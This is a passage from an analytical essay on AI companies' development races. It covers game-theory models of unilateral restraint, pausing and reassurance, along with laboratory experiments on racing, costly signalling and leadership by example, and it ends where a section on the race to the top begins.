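A developer that almost stops finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one third to about 1%. According to the model's formulas, its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, even after allowing for its better chance of survival. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, because the rival is both safer and more likely to win.

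Partial restraint reduces the developer's expected payoff much less. Cutting its research share to 10% lowers the risk by 7 points and its expected payoff by no more than about 3%. Cutting the share to 5% lowers the risk by 10 points and the payoff by no more than about 5%. The loss is small because the developer delays itself by only 10 to 15 months and keeps a reasonable chance at the prize. These estimates leave out revenue from customers during the race and assume that a developer keeps the same business, worth *B*, however late it finishes.

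Developers might not keep a promise to slow down. If all three voluntarily adopted the 0.06% share, any one of them would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also tested a rule requiring all three developers to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise capability research to 75% of their compute, because each month of speed now adds less danger. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to have little effect on speed. Six companies promised safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, developers do slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, since none can then get ahead. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and would also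 help foreign rivals.

### Why the rivals respond so little

When one developer slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Speed affects a developer's chance of winning most when that chance is close to one half, so a rival whose chance rises from one third toward one half has more reason to hurry. But its expected payoff has also grown, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and gains proportionally less from the same improvement in its chances.

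The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. If all the developers start level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too when

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2).

The rivals speed up when the prize is smaller than this threshold. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. For the rivals to slow, the prize must be worth more than 3 times *B* with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five.

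Gan's baseline, with three developers and a prize worth 3 times *B*, is exactly on the boundary. This follows from Gan's round-number assumption that the prize makes up half the industry's total value, which makes it worth as much as the three developers' businesses together. On the boundary the two effects cancel out, so a very small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others. If the prize were worth twice *B* instead, the others would speed up slightly and undo part of the benefit.

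Larger restraint by one developer slows the rivals in the baseline, because the second effect becomes stronger as their chances improve. When one developer has practically left the race, each of the other two has about a one in two chance of the prize. A month's delay then lowers a rival's expected payoff by about 2.25% by reducing its odds of winning, compared with 2.5% when all three were racing. The difference is small because the two remaining developers are still competing with each other.

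### The number of competitors

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, they tend to shrink the leader's lead, which leaves it less room for precautions. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, every team knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is 1, then going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from 0.2 to 0.1. That raises the average risk of disaster from 80% to 90%.

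Teams can be safer when they know less about their own and each other's capabilities. If two teams don't know even their own capabilities, the risk in the same example is 70%. A developer that reveals how advanced its models are may therefore intensify a race, though the authors also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than precautions in deciding who wins. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

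Adding developers also raises the hurdle in Gan's formula, because each developer has more rivals to win the prize from and its own delay removes a smaller part of the total hazard. If the prize stays at three times *B*, the hurdle with two developers is 5%, their research shares are 11% and the risk is 53%. With three developers, these figures are 8.3%, 50% and 75%. With four, they are 10.6%, 95% and 81%.

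These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger, so three developers at a given speed are as dangerous as two. Gan also tried assuming that each new developer adds its own fixed amount of hazard. Research shares can then fall as developers join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each additional developer brings its own compute.

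Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her employer, the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well try to win. This reasoning resembles the replacement argument.

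According to the article, if one firm credibly commits to investing in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan's formula gives that result only when the prize is large enough relative to the number of competitors. The disagreement matters most for modest restraint, where Gan's baseline predicts almost no response.

### Uncertain inputs and equally careful developers

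Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development. These figures are judgements, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the hurdle for a developer acting alone falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule would lower the risk from 25% to about 4%. If one developer almost stopped and the others carried on at the same speed, the risk would fall to about 18.5%. That fall is smaller than in the baseline, but still nearly a third of the fall under the common rule.

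The benefit of delay also depends on safety research being productive. If developers learned nothing from it, going slower would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. Racing developers would then not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to, and a developer that slowed down anyway would raise the risk.

Each developer in the model also keeps the same research share throughout. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. A developer that raced early and slowed down for the final months might therefore achieve more than one that held back the whole time, but the model cannot represent this strategy. It also cannot represent rivals that watch each other and adjust, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

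The model's most important omission for unilateral restraint is that some developers are more careful than others. All three developers in the model spend the same share of their compute on safety, learn equally fast and face the same hazard at a given speed. The danger from each developer also ends when it finishes, so the model leaves out anything a careless winner might do afterwards. Who wins therefore makes no difference to safety in the model, which leaves out Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals taking the lead.

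Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a race between countries in which the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate and the follower's AI is a separate source of catastrophe. If both developed at the pace of the three-company model, the follower's hazard after 18 months would be more than twice the leader's at the same level of capability.

If the three-company model included differences in how careful the developers are, restraint by a more careful developer would reduce risk less. That developer would create less of the total hazard, so slowing down would remove less of it. Any change in its rivals' speed, up or down, would matter more. The effect on who leads could then outweigh the direct benefit of slowing down. In Gan's baseline, a developer that almost stops leaves its rivals with about a 99% chance of winning the prize, which is harmless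 only if they are as careful as it is.

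## When does a rival have reason to slow down in return?

Unlike the developers in Gan's model, real ones can watch each other and change speed. Some say they would follow a pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support one if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), interprets these remarks as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. Such statements are easy to make, and they don't show whether a rival would gain by following.

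### A race against a safety threshold

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, works out when a rival would have reason to slow down in return. In its model, two firms develop the same technology. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress.

A safety threshold marks how much capability is safe at a given time. It rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and is usually more likely the further that firm has gone. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because models above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

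Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns a profit of exp(α*A* − β*B*). The firm's own progress raises this profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate *r*.

Pacing means developing at speed *g*, so that capability rises as fast as the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and pace forever, they face no risk and their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but their capability rises above the threshold and the hazard grows. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to a firm as the changing hazard it actually faces.

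### Three levels of danger

The main theorem divides the possibilities into three ranges:

| Effective hazard | Both always race | Both pace once level |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, each firm values a race more than lasting safety. Permanent pacing then can't be sustained, because either firm can secure at least the value of a race by racing alone. That firm will be the more advanced one, so the danger is the same as if both were racing, and its rival can't be any further ahead than it would be in a race.

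The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival always races. If the leader keeps to the threshold, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α from its own progress. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount either way, so β drops out. The leader avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, because the follower is still below the threshold. When the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down briefly and then racing again before it loses its lead.

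The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. When firms compete more directly, β is higher and the lower limit falls. Much of what each firm gains by racing then comes at the other's expense, so they lose less by slowing down together.

Both limits also fall when safety advances faster. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. Raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper limit from 1.0 to 0.8, which is below the hazard, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. A developer that shares its safety research might therefore change a rival's incentives without slowing down. But the model takes the speed of safety as given, so it can't show how much one developer's research would add to that speed.

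### What the leader believes about its rival

One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, *r* at 3 and *g* at 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1.0. Its effective hazard is 0.9, so it falls in the middle range. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time, but suppose one unit is ten years. Then a racing firm's own progress raises its profit at 20% a year, a racing rival lowers it at 10% a year, both firms discount the future at 30% a year, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. The paper's formulas imply that a race starting on the threshold would have a one in three chance of ending in disaster within five years, and an 80% chance within ten.

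The leader starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, which is one year of racing. If it paces while the follower races, the follower draws level after two years. The value of this slowdown to the leader depends on what the follower does next:

| Leader | Rival | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Races and never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Paces until level, then races | Always races | 0.3396 |
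| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |

The values are multiples of the leader's current profit per unit of time, so 0.3448 is about three and a half years' profit. The paper gives the first two, and its formulas imply the third. If the rival always races, slowing down costs the leader 1.5% of what it could have earned and brings only two safe years. The same slowdown earns the leader 7% more and leads to lasting safety if the rival will pace once the two are level. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is more than about 17%.

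In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it believes about the rival. It can't test those beliefs by watching the rival during the slowdown, because cooperative and uncooperative rivals both race until they draw level. Even a cooperative rival has a reason to catch up first, because if it slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so. A rival that keeps developing at full speed during another company's pause may therefore still be willing to slow down once it catches up.

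The longer its lead, the less reason the leader has to slow down. With a lead of 0.2, it needs to be about 48% confident that its rival will pace for slowing down to be worthwhile. With a lead of more than about 0.29, or three years, it does better by racing even if the rival is certain to pace. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows more precautions, but here the leader has to give up its whole lead before the rival slows.

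A rival that estimates the effective hazard at 0.4, below the lower limit, will keep racing after it catches up, whatever the leader has done. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

A slowdown can also come too late. A leader that is already above the threshold stays exposed to the hazard while it waits for safety to catch up. If it is far enough above, waiting leaves it worse off than racing on, even if the rival would cooperate.

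### The threat of renewed racing

Once the firms are level, each could still gain by pulling ahead if the other didn't respond. A simple threat, which economists call a grim trigger, can prevent this. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever if either one stops pacing.

Suppose again that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, with the other numbers as in the example. If both firms keep pacing, the outcome is worth 0.4 to each. A firm that breaks away sets off a race worth only 0.3448, so it does better to keep pacing. The threat of a race is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too, as long as the hazard is below the upper limit.

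If a firm promised to pace whatever its rival did, it would remove this deterrent. The rival could then earn about 0.417 by racing ahead, compared with 0.4 by pacing. So in the middle range, when two firms are level, one firm's unconditional restraint gives the other a reason to race, while restraint that would end if the other raced gives it a reason to pace. Above the upper limit, no threat is needed, because racing ahead of a firm that always paces is worth no more than pacing beside it. Below the lower limit, the firms prefer the race, so the threat of one doesn't deter them.

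Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe for everyone else. If the discount rate and a constant hazard add up to less than α, the middle range has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms in the example discount the future too heavily to meet this condition.

### Hidden progress

A threat to resume racing works less well if rivals are slow to notice a breach. Developers have unreleased models that outsiders haven't seen. The paper represents this with a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and releasing it. A firm that stops holding back can race for a time *L* before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can't close if both firms race from then on.

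The more the firms prefer pacing to racing, the longer the lag they can tolerate. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61, or six years if one unit is ten years. With a hazard of 0.55, just above the lower limit, it can survive a lag of only about 0.04, or five months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. When the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm doesn't benefit even from an undetected breach.

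*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This would shorten or remove the lag. The paper may understate the value of this commitment, because it assumes that unreleased AI models neither earn money nor cause danger. Real developers use unreleased models in their research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than a visible one and create risks before anyone outside knew about it.

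### Firms that stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each develop a technology at full speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again, so it can't threaten to resume racing. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so there is no further risk once both firms have stopped.

Two firms won't race forever if the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational. At some point, a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. If the firm stops there, it knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because stopping becomes the rival's best choice once its competitor has stopped. Neither firm therefore goes past that point in any equilibrium.

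Delays in learning that a rival has stopped undermine this. If the delay is too long, stopping first achieves little, and there are equilibria in which both firms race until a disaster happens. If the delay is shorter, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so the firms tend to go too far.

Fudenberg and Koh next consider two firms that would like to stop immediately if they could do so together, but each thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. The result depends on how much the firms trust each other to be rational. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, so signals of good faith could matter most here. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and doubling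 the odds that a rival is rational cuts the chance that they do to roughly a quarter of what it was.

Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement can destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A further improvement restores the equilibrium. In the model with a release lag, by contrast, shortening the lag can only make pacing easier to sustain. For a developer that hopes others will follow its restraint, more openness about rivals' progress may therefore backfire by tempting each company to wait for another to go first.

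### People in a laboratory race

These firms calculate correctly, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a simpler race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Once five rounds had passed, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

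Unsafe development also paid more in each round, but the winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, and losers faced none. After each round, the players saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got.

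If players must make the same choice in every round, this game has three ranges much like those in the theorem. When the maximum risk is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both equilibria are possible. The paper's payoffs imply that when the maximum risk is 60%, a player should choose safety only if it is at least 68% confident that its opponent will do the same. When the maximum risk is 90%, the player needs to be only 3% confident.

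From the second round on, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90%. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. People kept racing at a level of danger where even a slight expectation that their opponent would choose safety should have been enough to stop them.

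Players seemed to respond more to each other. If the opponent had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high among players who had just chosen safety, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 65%, and nearly three times as high among players who had just been unsafe themselves. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and some pairs may have been more reckless than others. In a model that allowed for this, the odds were only about a third higher for players who had just chosen safety, and the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

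The finding in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safety, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 27% in one version of the analysis and 34% in another. Only the second estimate was statistically significant, and barely so (*p* = 0.048).

The case is different when a leader slows down to let a rival catch up, because the rival is still racing. The estimates weakly suggest that a player who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent was more likely to stay unsafe the closer it came to the leader. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a racing follower to slow down just because the gap has narrowed, and somewhat more reason to expect it to respond to the leader's safe choices.

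The study also illustrates the danger of always choosing safety, whatever the opponent does. Its four strategies were always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because an opponent could start unsafe, then copy the safe player, and win by half a step with very little risk. At the 90% risk level, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

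An AI company's decision is very different from the one these players faced. The players took part for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5. They knew the exact risk, had one opponent and were accountable to nobody. The setback could not affect a player who fell behind, so the opponent's caution did not make that player any safer, whereas an AI catastrophe could destroy the loser along with the winner. Players also saw each other's choices at the end of every round, while an AI company may not learn for months that a rival has resumed training.

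## Can a first move convince rivals that it is safe to follow?

In a stag hunt, two developers can both prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither trusts the other to hold back. A first move can help by persuading the rival that the developer making it will hold back. But a developer can fake a pause, cut it short or use it to prepare a faster start, so the rival still has to judge whether to trust it.

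States face the same problem when they arm out of fear and frighten their neighbours into arming too. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and much of the theory about first moves comes from their work.

### Gestures that only a trustworthy actor would make

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studies players who don't know each other's motives. A trustworthy player wants to match the other side's restraint, as in the stag hunt, while an untrustworthy one wants to exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kydd finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do this by making a gesture risky enough to deter an untrustworthy player but not a trustworthy one.

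Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

| | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Only this player races | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player holds back | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy. If they play once, a trustworthy player expects 0 from holding back (a one in three chance of 2 and a two in three chance of −1) and 1/3 from racing, so it races. To hold back, it would need to think the other player was at least 50% likely to be trustworthy.

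We can now add an opening round in which all the payoffs are multiplied by a factor α. If trustworthy players hold back in this round and untrustworthy ones race, each player learns the other's type, and two trustworthy players can cooperate in the main round.

A trustworthy player that holds back in the opening round expects a payoff of 0 from that round and 2/3 from the main round. If it races instead, it expects α/3 from the opening round and 0 from the main round, because the other player concludes that it is untrustworthy. It therefore holds back if α is at most 2.

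An untrustworthy player expects 2α/3 from racing in the opening round, and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it expects to lose α/3 in the opening round and gain 2/3 by exploiting a trustworthy partner in the main one. Pretending doesn't pay if α is at least 2/3. So any opening gesture with between two thirds and twice the stakes of the main round separates the two types. In general, if *t* is the chance that the other player is trustworthy and is below one half, the range is

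2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Some gesture always falls in this range, because both types lose the same amount when the other side exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type also gives up the chance to exploit. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. If *t* is 10%, the opening stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the main stakes, and a developer that misjudged its rival's payoffs or suspicions could easily miss that range. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone races in both rounds, which Kydd sets aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to cooperate.

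Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that a state can in practice reassure its rivals with a gesture. They argue that a frightened state will find any meaningful gesture too dangerous to make, and that a safe gesture isn't convincing because a hostile state would make it too, to put its victims off guard.

### How people respond to costly gestures

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums with a new random partner each time. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The opening stakes ranged from a fifth to twice the size of the main stakes.

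Cooperative gestures were more informative when more was at stake, as Kydd predicts. When the opening stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of these gestures, so a gesture was only weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but many trustworthy players no longer took the risk. Trustworthy pairs were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the opening stakes were intermediate.

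But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, trustworthy pairs should always have cooperated in the main round, but the highest rate in any combination was 54%, when players had a two in three chance of a trustworthy partner. When the chance was one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

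Many players were too suspicious. Even when holding back was the better choice, trustworthy players raced 43% of the time in the opening round. When their partners made a cooperative gesture, the trustworthy players who had raced identified the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had held back. Executives with more at stake may reason more carefully than students, but some trustworthy rivals will probably misread even a well-chosen gesture.

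### Small steps, announced in advance

When trust is low, the first gesture has to be small, so it proves little. In 1962, during the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this problem, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and invites the other to match them, but does not require it to. It carries out each step on schedule and in a way the other side can check. The first steps are too small to endanger its security, and later ones grow if the other side responds. It keeps the means to retaliate, responds proportionately to any exploitation, and then returns to the plan. An untrustworthy actor could easily fake one small step, but it would have to give up more to keep to the whole schedule.

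In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested the idea in the laboratory. In the experiment, 96 people played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either continued to cooperate half the time or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation.

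People cooperated more after the announced strategy, and the difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated. It held even for people who chose second and could have exploited a cooperative move they had already seen.

Later experiments tested parts of the strategy. In one, a note promising to cooperate unconditionally led to more cooperation than a note promising to cooperate if the other player did, and both worked better than no note. In another, with 120 people, adding tit-for-tat, or copying the other player's last move, to GRIT brought no further benefit. These players needed less threat of retaliation to cooperate than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that promised to pace unconditionally would give its rival a reason to race. But the opponents in these experiments followed a script and lost nothing by continuing to cooperate,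 while a company that did the same could lose its customers.

### A leader who knows more

Rivals may trust a developer's motives and still doubt that the danger is real. A first move can also help persuade them of the danger if the developer knows something they don't. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks how a leader can persuade rational people to follow voluntarily when the leader has a reason to mislead them. A manager who praises a project may only want the staff to work harder, but a manager who starts working hard on it first is easier to believe.

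Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, study a simple version of this idea. Each of two players can keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution pays both players the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. Only the leader knows the amount.

Without further information, the follower expects to get back 30 pence from contributing, so it does better to keep the 40. But if the follower sees the leader contribute, the amount is probably not zero, because the leader would lose 40 pence by contributing if it were. The two remaining amounts average 45 pence, so the follower should contribute too. The leader can foresee this, so it will contribute even when the amount is only 30 pence, since both players then earn 60 pence instead of 40.

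In an experiment, 192 students played the game. Total contributions were 50% higher when followers could see the leader's choice than when they couldn't. Followers copied 81% of the leaders' contributions. Leaders facing the 30-pence amount contributed 75% of the time when followers could see their choice, compared with 15% when followers couldn't.

When both players knew the amount, letting the follower see the leader's choice didn't raise total contributions. At 30 pence, followers copied only a third of the leaders' contributions, which was just enough for a leader to break even. Followers never contributed when the leader didn't. In this experiment, then, the leader's example worked mainly by giving the follower information.

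A developer that has trained the most advanced model may have seen test results that its rivals haven't. If it only warns them, they may suspect that it wants to slow them down and protect its lead. A pause that hurts its own business makes the warning more credible. The pause will have less effect on rivals that have already run the same tests, or that think the results apply only to that developer's model.

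### Leaders in pollution games

Other experiments give followers full information and test whether a costly example is enough by itself. In a public-good game, players pay for something that benefits the group, while in a public-bad game they profit from something that harms it, such as pollution. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) describes a public-bad game in which five players each divide 20 tokens between a polluting project and a clean one. Moving a token to the clean project lowers its owner's earnings by 0.2 but raises those of each of the other four players by 0.1. Each player earns 4 if everyone pollutes as much as possible and 8 if nobody pollutes. One player chooses first, and the others see that choice before making their own.

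In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers put 13% less into the polluting project when a leader set a good example. The leaders gained from this, but less than they lost by setting the example.

These leaders were working for the researchers, who had told them to set a very good example. Of the 20 tokens each player could have put into pollution, the leaders put in an average of only 3.1, while their followers put in 15.4.

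Van der Heijden and Moxnes let ordinary participants lead in a later study, *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (2011). In the first ten rounds, leaders put 14.8 tokens into pollution and followers put in 15.5. Followers polluted almost as little as followers had under the much stricter leaders, so beyond some point a more extreme example may add little. The researchers suggest that two countries going halfway might achieve more than one going all the way.

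The experiment also varied the cost of leading. When clean choices cost leaders nothing, leaders polluted less, but followers responded less to their example. Each token a leader cut was associated with a cut of 0.08 tokens per follower, compared with 0.20 when leading was costly. With four followers, a response of 0.20 adds up to another 0.8 tokens, which nearly doubles the direct effect of the leader's cut. But a leader who cares only about personal profit needs a response of 0.5 per follower to break even, and recovers only 40% of the cost at 0.20. Both leaders and followers polluted more as the rounds went on.

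Public-good games give similar results. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2006), Güth, Levati and colleagues found that groups gave more when one member contributed first, and more still when that member could exclude others. They also found that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when the choice was left to them, even though groups with leaders did much better. Across this literature, first movers tend to give more than followers, and followers give more when the first mover gives more. But several studies find that having a leader makes little or no difference to the total contributed.

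An AI developer can't exclude its rivals from the market. It can expect some of them to follow partway, but if they respond as weakly as players did in the pollution games, it will need another reason to restrain itself.

### What rivals can learn from a pause

Rivals can see when a company releases a model and what safety policies it publishes. They usually can't see whether it has stopped a training run, or how much its own staff use an unreleased model. A company that secretly withholds a finished model makes a sacrifice without reassuring anyone. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model exists and that training has stopped, without revealing how the model works.

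Even a visible pause can have several explanations. A developer that is short of computer chips or stuck on a technical problem may call the resulting delay a safety measure. A developer may also pause because it expects customers and investors to reward a reputation for caution. If its share price rose after the announcement, a suspicious rival could conclude that the pause was marketing.

Suppose a rival thinks a developer has a one in three chance of being trustworthy. It believes that a trustworthy developer would announce a pause 80% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 40% of the time, perhaps because its model was late anyway. After the announcement, the rival should raise its trust from 33% to 50%, which is just enough for cooperation with the payoffs in Kydd's model. If an untrustworthy developer would announce a pause only 10% of the time, the rival's trust should rise to 80%.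 A pause is therefore more convincing when the developer has a finished model and customers waiting for it, because a company interested only in profit would then be less likely to pause.

The developer also has to interpret its rivals' response. In Kydd's model, a player that races in the opening round reveals itself as untrustworthy, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, even a cooperative follower keeps racing until it has caught up. A leading developer that ends its pause because its rivals didn't slow down immediately could therefore do so just before one of them was ready to join.

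### A rival who will never follow

With several rivals, a first move may reassure most of them and still fail. Suppose a single racing developer could cause a catastrophe or take the whole market, so that holding back is worthwhile only if everyone does it. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three rivals and 41% with four. With the payoffs in Kydd's model, a developer needs 50% confidence that all its rivals will hold back, so adding the fourth rival makes racing the better choice. If everyone knows that one company will never stop, the others have no reason to hold back, even if they trust each other completely.

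A holdout does less damage if the danger grows with the number of racers. In the pollution game, if four players stop polluting and the fifth never does, the four earn 6 each, which is less than the 8 they would earn if everyone stopped but more than the 4 if nobody did. The holdout earns 12. Any of the four could earn 4 more by polluting again, so their cooperation depends on goodwill or on the fear that the others would then pollute too. If two players hold out, the remaining three earn 4 each, the same as if everyone polluted.

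## Can one developer make a safeguard standard by showing that it works?

The leaders in the pollution games paid to set an example, and anyone who followed them had to pay too. But some AI safeguards may cost less than rivals fear. The feasibility argument for acting first is that if one developer adopts such a safeguard and stays competitive, its rivals learn that they could afford it and lawmakers learn that they could require it.

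### What a demonstration tells rivals and lawmakers

Suppose a safeguard would bring a company benefits worth 4, such as customers who value safety and fewer lawsuits. The company thinks the safeguard is equally likely to cost 2 or 10, so it expects to pay 6 and doesn't adopt it. Then a rival adopts it and shows that it costs 2. The company would now gain 2 by adopting it too, whether or not it trusts the rival or expects anyone else to follow.

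A demonstration can also discourage rivals by showing that a safeguard costs more than they expected. A company that expects a benefit of 7 and a cost of 6 would adopt the safeguard, but not if the demonstration shows that the cost is 10.

Lawmakers, unlike companies, can count benefits to the public. If a safeguard costs 2 and is worth only 1 to each company but 20 to the public, no company will adopt it voluntarily. But a legislature that had feared a cost of 30 has reason to require it once the first developer shows that the cost is 2. The first developer can therefore change the outcome even if every rival ignores its example.

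In Kydd's model, a gesture reassures a rival because an untrustworthy player would not sacrifice so much to make it, whereas a demonstration persuades because the safeguard requires little sacrifice. A developer that stresses how much it gives up by being cautious may convince others that it is sincere, but it also gives them a reason not to copy it.

A safeguard that one company can afford may still be too expensive for another with less money or different customers. A promise to use a safeguard is also weaker evidence that it is practical than a record of keeping that promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. That is true only while the company keeps its commitment. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, for example,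 looked feasible until the company dropped it.

### The race to the top

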